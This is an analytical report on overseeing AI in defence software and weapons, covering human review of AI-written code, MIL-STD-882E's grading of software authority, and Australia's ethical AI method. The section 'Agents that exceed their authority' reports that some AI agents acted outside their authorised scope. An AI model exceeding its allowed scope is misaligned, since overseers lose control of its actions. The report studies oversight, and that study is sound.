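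The rule prevents anyone from blaming the assistant, but it is less help in finding someone who can explain what happened, which Kozlovski considers the other half of accountability. The developer can explain what she asked for and the reviewer can explain what he checked, but perhaps neither knows that flight announcements use UTC. A defence programme could borrow the idea of responsible charge and name one person for each safety-critical function who must be able to answer questions about it.

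The duty to get human approval also depends on whether a function is safety-critical and whether a change is "AI-generated", and the instruction leaves both judgements to others. It does not define "safety-critical", although a separate military standard grades software by its control over hazards. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that prompting, manual editing and checking can be so intertwined that a reviewer can hardly tell AI-assisted code from AI-authored code.

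Company records may not reliably show whether AI wrote a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that logged its developers' use of AI tools and also labelled AI-made changes. Of 113 developers whose logs showed no AI use, 36 had submitted at least one change with the AI label. The safest policy for the launcher would be to require human approval of every change to a safety-critical function, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The instruction allows this because it sets only a minimum.

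### Defects in AI-written code

Recent tests support the decision to treat AI-written code as unverified. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six AI agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what each program should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but was both working and secure in only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent.

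The agents did best on memory errors, which careful programmers routinely guard against, but only 34 per cent of those attempts were both working and secure. They did worst when security depended on an unwritten policy, such as which data to withhold, with a success rate below 1 per cent. For access control, meaning who may do what, the rate was 18 per cent. If the launcher's requirements don't specify who may cancel a no-fire zone, an assistant could easily write code that lets anyone at the console do it.

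Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking for secure code. For three of the four models they retested, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 15 to 22 percentage points, although most programs still failed. The Pentagon instruction's requirement to train developers in prompting for secure code therefore seems worthwhile, but it does not replace review.

The benchmark shows that code that works may well be insecure. Its figures do not mean that three quarters of AI-written code in real projects is insecure, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities and the agents worked without human help. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes one of the six models, though that model ranked in the middle.

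Old software may make the problem worse. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents on C and C++, two languages common in embedded systems. Every agent, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. Weapons stay in service for decades, so an assistant that updates a launcher's software may copy insecure patterns from old code. In tests on web software, secure surrounding code improved the results.

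Measurements from real projects are more favourable to AI. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers had marked as AI-made with older human code from the same projects. An automated scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Many of the alerts in both groups concerned unused or ineffective code, which is often harmless. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, and in C the AI code drew more alerts overall. The AI code also needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days.

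The two sets of results can both be right. Wu and colleagues tested what agents produce alone, while Mao and colleagues measured code that developers had selected, edited and added to their projects. Human checking may explain part of the difference, which would support the Pentagon's rule. But the developers in the second study mostly used AI for small, local changes, which are easier to get right.

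### Whether reviewers can keep up

If AI code is acceptable because humans check it, the rule depends on *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. The company that He and colleagues studied offers the best evidence so far of what happens to reviewers when AI speeds up coding. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a reviewer normally checks before the team merges it into the main code. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

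| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

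Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI accounted for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was about 1.5 times. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) stayed roughly flat.

The rates could have stayed flat even if reviewers had not coped, because the merge rate partly measures how lenient reviewers are, and a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. He and his colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the figures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. A change that gave a launcher the wrong time zone would count as a successful merge, with no revert, until an ambulance flew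 over one night and somebody noticed the error.

The figures on reviewers' work are more direct evidence of their capacity. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up largely by moving review to software, and these figures imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

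None of this proves that the reviewers became careless, since a person can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. AI-labelled pull requests also received slightly more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging. The study does not measure what share of errors the reviewers caught, before or after.

The company also differs from a defence programme. It sells business software, places no limit on spending on AI tools and has many new projects. In its older projects, the gain in output from adopting AI was only about 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance, so a team maintaining old launcher software might see a smaller increase in code. The Pentagon's rule would also not allow the company's solution for critical functions, because a person has to approve changes to them.

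Evidence from public projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though it cautions that somebody may have looked at them without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI in repositories for AI research and development. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor.

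Automated review may not reduce human reviewers' work much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. A second model might still catch some of the first one's mistakes, because Wu and colleagues found that different models secured different tasks. At least one of the six models succeeded on 44 per cent of the tasks, compared with 25 per cent for the best single model.

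The Pentagon's rule requires human approval only for critical functions, which is sensible if reviewers' time is scarce. But this gives a busy programme a reason to classify fewer functions as critical. The rule also sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on a reviewer's workload, so an approval without comment would satisfy it. A programme could estimate *d* by planting errors, as it would for requirements, and slow the flow of changes when *d* falls.

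### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason. Approving an agent's output does not by itself limit what the agent does. The reviewer of the no-fire zone can reject the 80 lines an agent submits, but only after the agent has finished its work. The instruction's section on AI in software development has no provisions specific to agents. Code.mil's guidance comes closer, as it recommends logging each agent's actions and strictly controlling what can leave the environment in which a model runs.

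## How a US military safety standard grades software's authority

The Pentagon's coding rule requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions but does not define "safety-critical". The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a function as safety-critical if its failure would directly cause a catastrophic or critical accident, such as one that kills somebody. The standard also grades software by its authority over dangerous equipment and requires more checking as that authority grows. Engineers who use it therefore have to put in writing how subordinate a piece of software is to human control.

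The 2012 text still appears to be in force, with small amendments. In September 2023 the department issued Change 1, which added text on reducing harm to civilians and made some minor edits, none of them to the software tables (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Air Force had already drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021 (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). A joint working group then considered 31 outside standards as replacements and found none adequate.

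DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that the group's technical team had identified 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. The Air Force was to prepare 882F only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. The Air Force does not seem to have published 882F since. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the latest version. In May 2026, a rule for an Air Force test centre, Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), still relied on that version.

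### Five categories of control

Engineers work out hardware risk from how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, because engineers can rarely tell from past records how often a newly written function will fail.

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware without the possibility of "predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity" to prevent an accident |
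| 2 | Semi-Autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that requires an operator to take a predetermined action immediately |
| 3 | Redundant Fault Tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases, redundant and independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
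| 4 | Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but does not require the operator to act to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No Safety Impact | Has no authority over safety-significant hardware and provides no safety-significant information |

The standard does not define "control entity", which could presumably be a person or another machine. More important for human control, software can rank high without moving anything. A program that only displays a symbol can be Semi-Autonomous, one step below a program that fires the weapon.

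### The criticality index

Engineers combine the control category with the severity of the worst accident the function could contribute to. A Catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical accident could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal accident could make someone miss a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything milder is Negligible. Each level also has an environmental test. Combining the category and severity gives a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

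| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the minimum work that the programme must do, which the standard calls the level of rigour.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
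|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the function | None | None |

A design with an index of 1 needs the most checking, but it can still be acceptable. The standard even lets the military use poorly checked software, provided that somebody accepts the risk on the record. If a programme leaves the checking undone, its manager must document a decision either to pay for the missing work or to seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

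### One classifier in three arrangements

The air base's radar shows how the grading works. The accident to prevent is a missile hitting a light aircraft, which would kill the pilot and so counts as Catastrophic. Suppose the engineers change only how the base uses the classifier, not its code or training.

At first the label is one source of information among several. The radar detects a drone at five kilometres, flying at 20 metres a second, so the operator has about four minutes to look at a camera picture, check a list of expected flights and telephone the control tower. Nothing fires unless she acts. The classifier is Influential, and its index is 3.

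A strict assessor might choose Redundant Fault Tolerant and an index of 2. The standard defines "safety-related" to cover only Marginal and Negligible accidents, so a label that could cause a pilot's death would be safety-critical information. But the matrix has a cell that combines Influential software with Catastrophic accidents, so the standard isn't entirely consistent.

Suppose drones come over a ridge 500 metres away at 60 metres a second, so the operator has about eight seconds. A red symbol appears, and her orders are to press the button when she sees it. Semi-Autonomous fits this case better than Redundant Fault Tolerant, since it covers displays that demand an immediate, predetermined action. The contractor might choose Redundant Fault Tolerant because a person still completes the command, but that category also requires independent safeguards and more than one source of information,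 and the operator has only the label. The Semi-Autonomous definition mainly describes warnings, where the operator acts to prevent an accident, whereas here acting on a false label causes one. She depends on the display just as much, though, so the index rises to 1.

Finally, the engineers remove the button, and the label "drone" launches the missile. The classifier is now Autonomous, again with an index of 1.

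The last column below shows the case where the only aircraft at risk is unmanned and worth $4 million, which would make the accident Critical.

| Use of the label | Category | Index if a pilot could die | Index if only the unmanned aircraft is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source among several, with minutes to decide | Influential | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt for immediate action, with no other source | Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 |
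| Automatic trigger | Autonomous | 1 | 1 |

When only the unmanned aircraft is at risk, the required work increases at each step. When a pilot could die, it increases only when the label becomes a prompt, at which point the programme must also analyse the detailed design and the code. Removing the button adds no further work, so in this case the index treats an operator who has to obey a symbol within eight seconds the same as no operator.

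### Authority depends on the whole arrangement

The classifier is identical in all three cases, so its authority must depend partly on the time available, the operator's other sources of information and her orders. The standard allows for this by defining a control category as a grading of a function "in context with its system behavior". If a user lacks time or independent information, software that its makers call an adviser has more authority in practice than the name suggests. Patriot air-defence crews faced this problem in 2003.

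The standard's note on Semi-Autonomous displays assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. This wording is probably backwards. If the note is meant to require enough time for the operator to respond, then software that leaves too little time is Autonomous, even if the operator has a button to press.

The same console could also move from Influential to Semi-Autonomous within an afternoon, depending on how fast the drones fly and where they appear, so engineers should grade the classifier for the most hurried situation in which the base expects to use it. Connecting old equipment to a new system can also change its category. If the base bought the radar only to watch birds and later connected it to a launcher, the radar software's authority would increase even if nobody changed its code. The standard calls for engineers to reassess older software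 when they add it to a larger group of systems.

Other parts of the standard also treat human vigilance as a weak safeguard. It ranks ways of reducing a hazard by effectiveness, with designing the hazard out first, warning devices fourth, and procedures and training last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction to "check the label before firing" would be one such procedure.

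A rule at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. An analyst who relies on a human action as a major safeguard therefore cannot rate an accident as less likely than level C. The complex uses its own risk matrix, but in MIL-STD-882E level C means "Occasional", and a Catastrophic accident at that level is a High risk.

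Contractors have a reason to describe software as advisory, because a less critical index means less work. A programme could test the description by planting false labels in an exercise. If operators caught only 2 of 20, the programme would struggle to defend calling the classifier Influential.

The grading is a limited measure of human control because more analysis makes the classifier more trustworthy without giving the operator more time. The standard also defines an accident as *unintentional* harm, so, like meaningful human control, it does not rule out a deliberate attack on civilians.

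### Why learned components are hard to analyse

An index of 1 requires analysis of the code. This works well for the launcher's no-fire zones, because an engineer can find the line that compares two time values and check it. A neural network, the usual basis for a modern classifier, has no such line. Its program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour comes from perhaps millions of values set during training. An engineer can confirm that the multiplication is right without learning why the network labels one echo "drone" and another "bird".

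The radar's reliance on the echo of waves came from its training recordings, not from any line of code. The standard's definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so it arguably covers the learned values, but the required tasks include no method for analysing them. Analysing requirements doesn't solve the problem either, because the training examples determine most of what even a clear requirement like "label drones correctly" means in practice.

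The programme can test more, but showing a very low failure rate by testing alone takes a great many tests. If a classifier fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below a chosen value of *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests with no failures. The standard generally treats a probability of less than one in a million as "Improbable", and showing that would take about three million failure-free tests. The test conditions would also have to match real use, because even three million recordings from the same two places would not have revealed the classifier's reliance on waves.

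Green, a Navy engineer giving his own views, quotes the cover letter of the draft 882F, which calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The letter explains that software safety analysis had long assumed software was deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

That diagnosis is only partly right. The Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed and deterministic, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The radar's classifier is learned AI, so it will give the same echo the same label every time, but nobody can work out from the code how it will label a new echo. With learning AI, the system in operation may also no longer be the one that the engineers tested.

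### How US safety specialists are responding

The draft 882F included AI in its process for assuring software and set out some safety tasks for contractors. But its criticality matrix for AI and the accompanying index were unfinished. Until a new edition appears, programmes have to borrow from proposals made by specialists in the armed services.

The most developed proposal keeps the standard's idea of graded rigour. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out fourteen tasks for Navy programmes, which Green describes as spanning requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. A programme applies tasks according to the confidence it needs, and each task includes questions to help developers judge whether the AI is safe and reliable. NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command, had earlier said in slides that expectations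 of an AI system should include how likely it is to succeed. For the radar, that would mean a required success rate for each kind of contact and each kind of terrain.

Green also lists proposed analyses of the training data, including a data hazard assessment. He reports that causes of failure include data that leave out some scenarios, too few unusual examples and wrong labels. An analyst who checked where the recordings came from might well have noticed that most of the light aircraft were near the sea. This seems a better use of time than reading the network's code, though somebody would still have to think to ask about waves.

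The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started similar work, which includes collecting and curating safety data (Mutuel, 2024, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*). None of these proposals has the force of the standard, so a contractor would have to follow them only if a contract or a service's own rules required it.

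Some faults will appear only in use. A House subcommittee draft from May 2026 would set up a way for defence staff and contractors to report AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. It would cover cases where a system operated outside its approved guardrails or could foreseeably have caused unintended harm. Other bases could then learn from one base's near miss with a light aircraft, provided the crew realised the label had been wrong.

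Engineers can also limit what a learned component can do. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes giving each part of a system an "authorised power", a fixed range of actions it may take without referring to a superior. It must refer any other action up the chain of command, ultimately to a human leader. The paper argues that the leader cannot take responsibility for what the system does without knowing what part machine learning plays in its decisions and which component may act on them.

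For the radar, engineers could add a short conventional program that blocks the launcher whenever the airspace is open to civil traffic or a contact's transponder identifies it as a civil aircraft. If the safeguards covered each hazardous condition and the operator had time to use other sources, engineers could justifiably grade the classifier Redundant Fault Tolerant. Its index would move from 1 to the less critical 2, so the standard would no longer require the code analysis, which reveals little about a neural network. The blocking program would need strict checking instead, but people can read it line by line. The program would still not protect a student pilot who strayed into closed airspace with the transponder switched off.

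## Australia's ethical AI method applied to a command system

MIL-STD-882E grades software by the accidents it could cause, which leaves open many ethical questions about a military system. Australian defence scientists have tried to get engineers to ask those questions while the design can still be changed. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives project teams a list of questions about responsibility, control, trust, law and record-keeping, and three documents for recording risks and assigning work.

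The method came from a 2019 workshop in Canberra attended by 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, defence companies, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Participants could use an online platform to propose ethical claims, attach evidence and vote, but only 56 did. The organisers built the method's topics from claims with strong evidence and more than 80 per cent agreement, then consulted others in Defence. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report to support possible future policy, but it is not itself policy.

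### Five questions and twenty topics

Workshop participants pointed out that existing principles for ethical AI can contradict each other. Devitt and colleagues therefore chose not to write another set, and instead sorted twenty topics into five "facets", each with a main question.

| Facet | Main question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, education |
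| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Confidence, effectiveness, human factors, integration, resilience, scope, transparency |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Authority pathway, data subjects, misuse and risks, safety, sovereign capability, supply chain, testing and evaluation |
| Law | What does lawful use require? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability, explainability |

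Each topic leads to narrower questions. Under "command", a team asks whether using AI changes a commander's responsibility and whether programmers should share it. Under "confidence", it asks what a confidence figure such as 65 per cent means and what happens if the advice is wrong. Under "protected symbols", it asks whether software could recognise a red cross on a hospital roof, and whether an enemy could fool it by painting one on an ammunition store. Under "traceability", it asks whether investigators could "rewind" a decision after something went wrong.

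### From a value to a named owner

The first of the three tools is a checklist. The team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators, and what prevents misuse. It also states which ethical framework it is using, brings in experts, and chooses suitable verification and validation methods.

The second tool is a risk matrix, with a row for each activity and a column for the person responsible. The third, a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold that the draft does not specify. In it, the contractor would answer the five main questions, name its legal and ethical experts, and state when in the design it will run legal and ethical tests. The plan would also inform the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.

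A team cannot test for "responsibility" directly, so it has to narrow the term. The education topic starts to narrow it by requiring commanders to understand a system's behaviour and the possible consequences of using it. In the air base radar case, the commander did not know that the engineers had recorded their training echoes in only two places. The team could therefore write this requirement: "The console shall show whether engineers have tested the classifier in the current terrain, and commanders shall be able to interpret the display." The matrix row might look like this.

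| Column | Entry for the radar |
|---|---|
| Activity | Prepare the radar for use at a new base |
| Ethical issue | Responsibility: education |
| Risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses it | High |
| Actions | Add a terrain warning to the console, train commanders, and test them on ten situations |
| Timeline | Before the radar goes into service |
| Outcome | Every commander judges at least nine of the ten situations correctly |
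| Assignee | The head of operator training, by name |
| Status | Two commanders failed; engineers are revising the display |

The vague value now has a requirement, a test with a pass mark, and an owner. But the method leaves most of this work to the team. In Devitt and colleagues' sample row, the activity is "AI project activity", the action is to evaluate bias and remove it, and the owner is "Stakeholder #1".

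### One operator and seventeen vehicles

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) formally applied the method for the first time. They chose a command system, although the workshop's organisers had left command out of their list of military settings to avoid overlap with the others. The organisers did, however, acknowledge significant evidence that AI would affect command the most.

The study started from Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States that lets one operator direct several uncrewed vehicles at once. In a 2018 exercise, a single operator managed 17 vehicles. Each usually needs a team of about four, so the operator did the work of about 68 people. Allied IMPACT was not built for real operations, so Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a successor that armed forces could deploy and added two functions they expected it to have.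 The table shows the main functions they examined and a risk they found in each.

| Function | What it does | Ethical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Play calling | The operator chooses a "play", such as "search an area", and the software suggests a vehicle and a plan | The list of plays may exclude a better plan that the operator can see |
| Policy check | Compares plans with rules, such as limits on airspace | The operator may not know which rule blocked a plan, or be able to override it |
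| Authority Pathway | Takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon release | The operator may confuse one engagement with another |
| Briefing and records | Reports events, explains some recommendations and logs where data came from | Reports may disagree with what other parts of the system show |
| Workload monitoring (future) | Uses voice and eye tracking to judge how busy the operator is, then takes over tasks and shortens messages | The operator may miss vital information but still get the blame |
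| Automated sensor watching (future) | Classifies people and objects in the vehicles' sensor feeds | Training data from one region may cause fatal errors in another |

Some of these risks had already appeared in the 2018 exercise. Operators could not always tell which engagement the Authority Pathway referred to, and at one point it failed to update during an engagement. The briefing software also gave details of a weapons engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. Messages arrived without alerts and operators could not acknowledge them, so an investigator reading the logs would have struggled to tell whether an operator had ignored a warning or never seen it.

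The other risks are hypothetical. Gaetjens and colleagues explored them in seven invented scenarios. In one, a tired operator is working on a busy training exercise. The software classifies him as overloaded, so it starts to allocate vehicles itself and shortens his messages. It cannot reassign vehicles that he has already put on low-priority tasks, so it sends less suitable ones on urgent missions, and its choices get worse as fewer vehicles remain. The screen shows each allocation, but he is concentrating on something else. By the time he catches up, changing the plan would disrupt too many missions, and several fail. An alert colleague who approves every allocation in the same exercise does much better.

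None of those allocations would have looked important enough individually to need a person's approval, but together they caused the harm. Gaetjens and colleagues therefore ask whether software should have to seek approval after a certain number of decisions.

In another scenario, an operator finds a faster route for a surveillance drone that briefly crosses civilian airspace. Air traffic control confirms that the route is clear, but the policy check blocks it and the operator cannot find out why. The drone arrives after the mission has ended. The rule defeated its own purpose here, but a limit that any operator could override would protect civilians less. The study does not settle who should be able to override it.

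A third scenario tests whether people could take over if the software failed. A cyberattack disables the system while one operator is running 30 vehicles, which would normally take about 120 people. The operator learned to control vehicles manually in training but has not done so for months. In theory the operator can still step in, but one person has no realistic chance of doing all the work.

Too much trust in the software can also be dangerous. In a fourth scenario, a ground robot finds toys and books in a building, and the software classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers nearby think the people are enemy fighters but aren't sure. The software gives no confidence rating, and the commander, who has little experience with such systems, assumes the classification is right and orders tear gas. The people inside turn out to be fighters, and soldiers are hurt in the fight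 that follows.

### Gaps in accountability, training and data

Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence act on three problems that would affect most of its AI systems. The first was accountability. They wanted a framework to define which decisions software may make alone, who is responsible for them, and how much a person must know about a recommendation before they can fairly be held responsible for approving it.

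They considered two ways to assign responsibility. Defence could spread it among everyone who contributed to a decision, including designers. This would give designers a reason to deal with ethical risks early, but might also make them answer for things they could not control. Or Defence could treat the operator as a commander who answers for the software's decisions, even those made without her approval. That fits the military hierarchy, but an operator doing the work of 68 people may need a higher rank and much better training. Without that rank and training, she could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

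The second problem was education. Commanders and operators need to know how a system produces its recommendations, when to question them, and how to override them. Designers need to know when users will be held responsible for the system, so they can give those users the information and time they need.

Third, Defence needed rules for collecting, processing, storing and reusing the data its AI relies on. Old military records probably include too few women, and public data sets may be of doubtful quality. In one scenario, engineers train the workload monitor mostly on the voices of white men who are native English speakers. The monitor then overstates how much other people are struggling, and Defence rejects them as operators.

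These were possible gaps more than proven ones. Gaetjens and colleagues did not have time to review Defence's existing policies and acknowledged that some might already cover these problems. One person did the work in about eight weeks. Two of the six experts interviewed were co-authors of the study, and one of them, Kate Devitt, was also the method's lead author. The study shows that the method can produce a long list of sensible questions about a complicated system, but not that engineers using another method would have missed them.

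Much the same applies to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a paper with the same title as the original report. It describes how an industry-led, government-funded project built Athena AI. Bornstein works for the company, also called Athena AI, and Devitt is again a co-author.

However, the command-system study found that the method needed to define terms such as "ethical risk" and to treat data as its own topic. The method's "accountability" topic deals mainly with keeping records and explaining decisions, but the most serious gap the study found was about who is responsible for the result.

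### Tracing a failure from cause to consequence

A team can work through all twenty topics without finding the exact point at which an operator can no longer use the software's advice. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the engineering company Synoptix, propose a five-step procedure for finding such points during design. "Left shifting" means moving a task to an earlier stage of a project.

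1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes, with each one observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point at which information passes from one lane to the other.
3. Check each of those points against a general list of failures.
4. Restate the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

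Analysts use the list to ask about the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. An output is unstable if a small change in the input alters it a lot, and a system is robust if its performance declines only gradually near the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Analysts also ask whether the operator will use the output as the designers intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it.

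The paper's abstract refers to an AI assistant for a command-and-control system, and the worked example is a hypothetical assistant for air traffic control. When an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, the assistant recommends its place in the queue. The idea came from a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

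One failure on the list is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation. Larwood and colleagues give two possible causes. Either the situation may be near the edge of what the designers planned for, so the software performs badly, or small changes in the data may keep reordering the queue, so the recommendation changes while the controller is still reading it.

The controller first loses time, which cancels the benefit of having an assistant. She might then accept a landing order that she does not understand, which is misuse. If the problem keeps recurring, she may ignore all the recommendations, including the good ones. The same fault can therefore cause too much reliance or too little, and a designer who guards only against automation bias would miss the risk of too little.

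Each cause needs a different remedy. Engineers could add a warning for when the software nears the limits of its design, though it can be hard to detect when that happens. They could make the software keep its current recommendation until a new one is clearly better. To catch misuse, a supervisor could look for odd patterns in what controllers accept. For example, a controller who approves every recommendation within a second is probably not checking them.

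The framework doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, and its only demonstration is an invented case. But it would suit the Australian command system well. An analyst who drew the tired operator's lane next to the software's would have had to mark each message about a vehicle allocation and ask what happens if the operator doesn't read it. The European Defence Agency's work on trustworthy military AI also covers human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape the systems they use.

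### Tool or teammate

Software that takes over tasks from a tired operator acts somewhat like a colleague. Some researchers therefore speak of human-machine teams, while others insist that the machine is only a tool.

The first reason to call the software a "teammate" is workload, because one person cannot direct 17 vehicles step by step. Gaetjens and colleagues expect future command systems to act like a good human assistant, noticing when the operator is struggling, checking for mistakes and taking on some of the work. Larwood and colleagues argue that such teams rely on cooperation more than one-way instruction, and that an operator's intentions can conflict with the machine's goals. Designers who think of software as a passive instrument might never look for that conflict. Devitt and colleagues point out that requiring a person to make every decision can also be dangerous when defending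 against fast incoming attacks.

The case for calling software a "tool" is that "teammate" suggests qualities it does not have. Devitt and colleagues use a model in which people trust each other for their competence and for their integrity, which includes motives, honesty and character. Software can be competent, but any integrity belongs to the people who build and run it. A soldier who thinks of a program as a comrade may therefore trust it for the wrong reasons. Treating software as a teammate could also open a responsibility gap, because no court can punish software.

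Gaetjens and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that borrows from both views, in which the software is a junior member of the armed forces and the operator is its commander. The questions are then which decisions the junior could make without asking, and whether the commander would still answer for them. This is a useful way to set limits on the software's authority, as long as nobody concludes that the software shares the commander's responsibility.

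The tool view seems right about authority and blame, while the teammate view is more helpful for designing how people and software exchange information. The two views conflict when software decides for itself that a person needs help. A subordinate tool could still take over vehicle allocation, but only if the operator or a superior had agreed beforehand and the operator could take the task back. The tired operator could have taken it back in theory, but to make that possible in practice, the software would have to alert him after the first poor allocation, while there were still vehicles left to move.

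### Whether a checklist can stop a project

Critics of AI ethics programmes worry that teams will write down their concerns, fill in the forms and carry on as planned.

The Australian tools are open to this objection. Teams use the matrix to estimate the risk "to the project objectives", so a danger to civilians might get a low score if it doesn't threaten the project. The sample row gives the benefit of removing bias as a lower risk to the AI project, for instance through more stakeholder support. No step in the checklist requires a team to stop, and the matrix doesn't prevent a system from entering service with a row still marked "50% complete".

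Devitt and colleagues reply, in effect, that the method is meant to make people accountable. Somebody has to consider each ethical risk, and the team assigns it to a person who answers for how they deal with it. If a manager ignores a recorded risk, investigators can later show that he knew about it, which gives him a reason to act. The assurance plan would have more force than the matrix because the contract would require the contractor to provide it, but it is only a draft in the report.

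This reply is only partly convincing. A named owner who cannot delay a project can do little except report that the risk remains. MIL-STD-882E at least requires someone to formally accept a risk the programme has not dealt with, but the Australian matrix has no column for that decision. Gaetjens and colleagues suggested a stronger rule. Teams would rate each topic from 1 to 3, with 3 meaning a significant risk that they must address before deployment.

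Somebody outside the project could also judge its risks. *From AI ethics principles to practices* proposes an independent ethics board, with members from several groups, that would turn principles into specific requirements for each stage of a system's life and set criteria for balancing conflicting principles. The board's members would have less reason than the project's managers to give a risk a low score.

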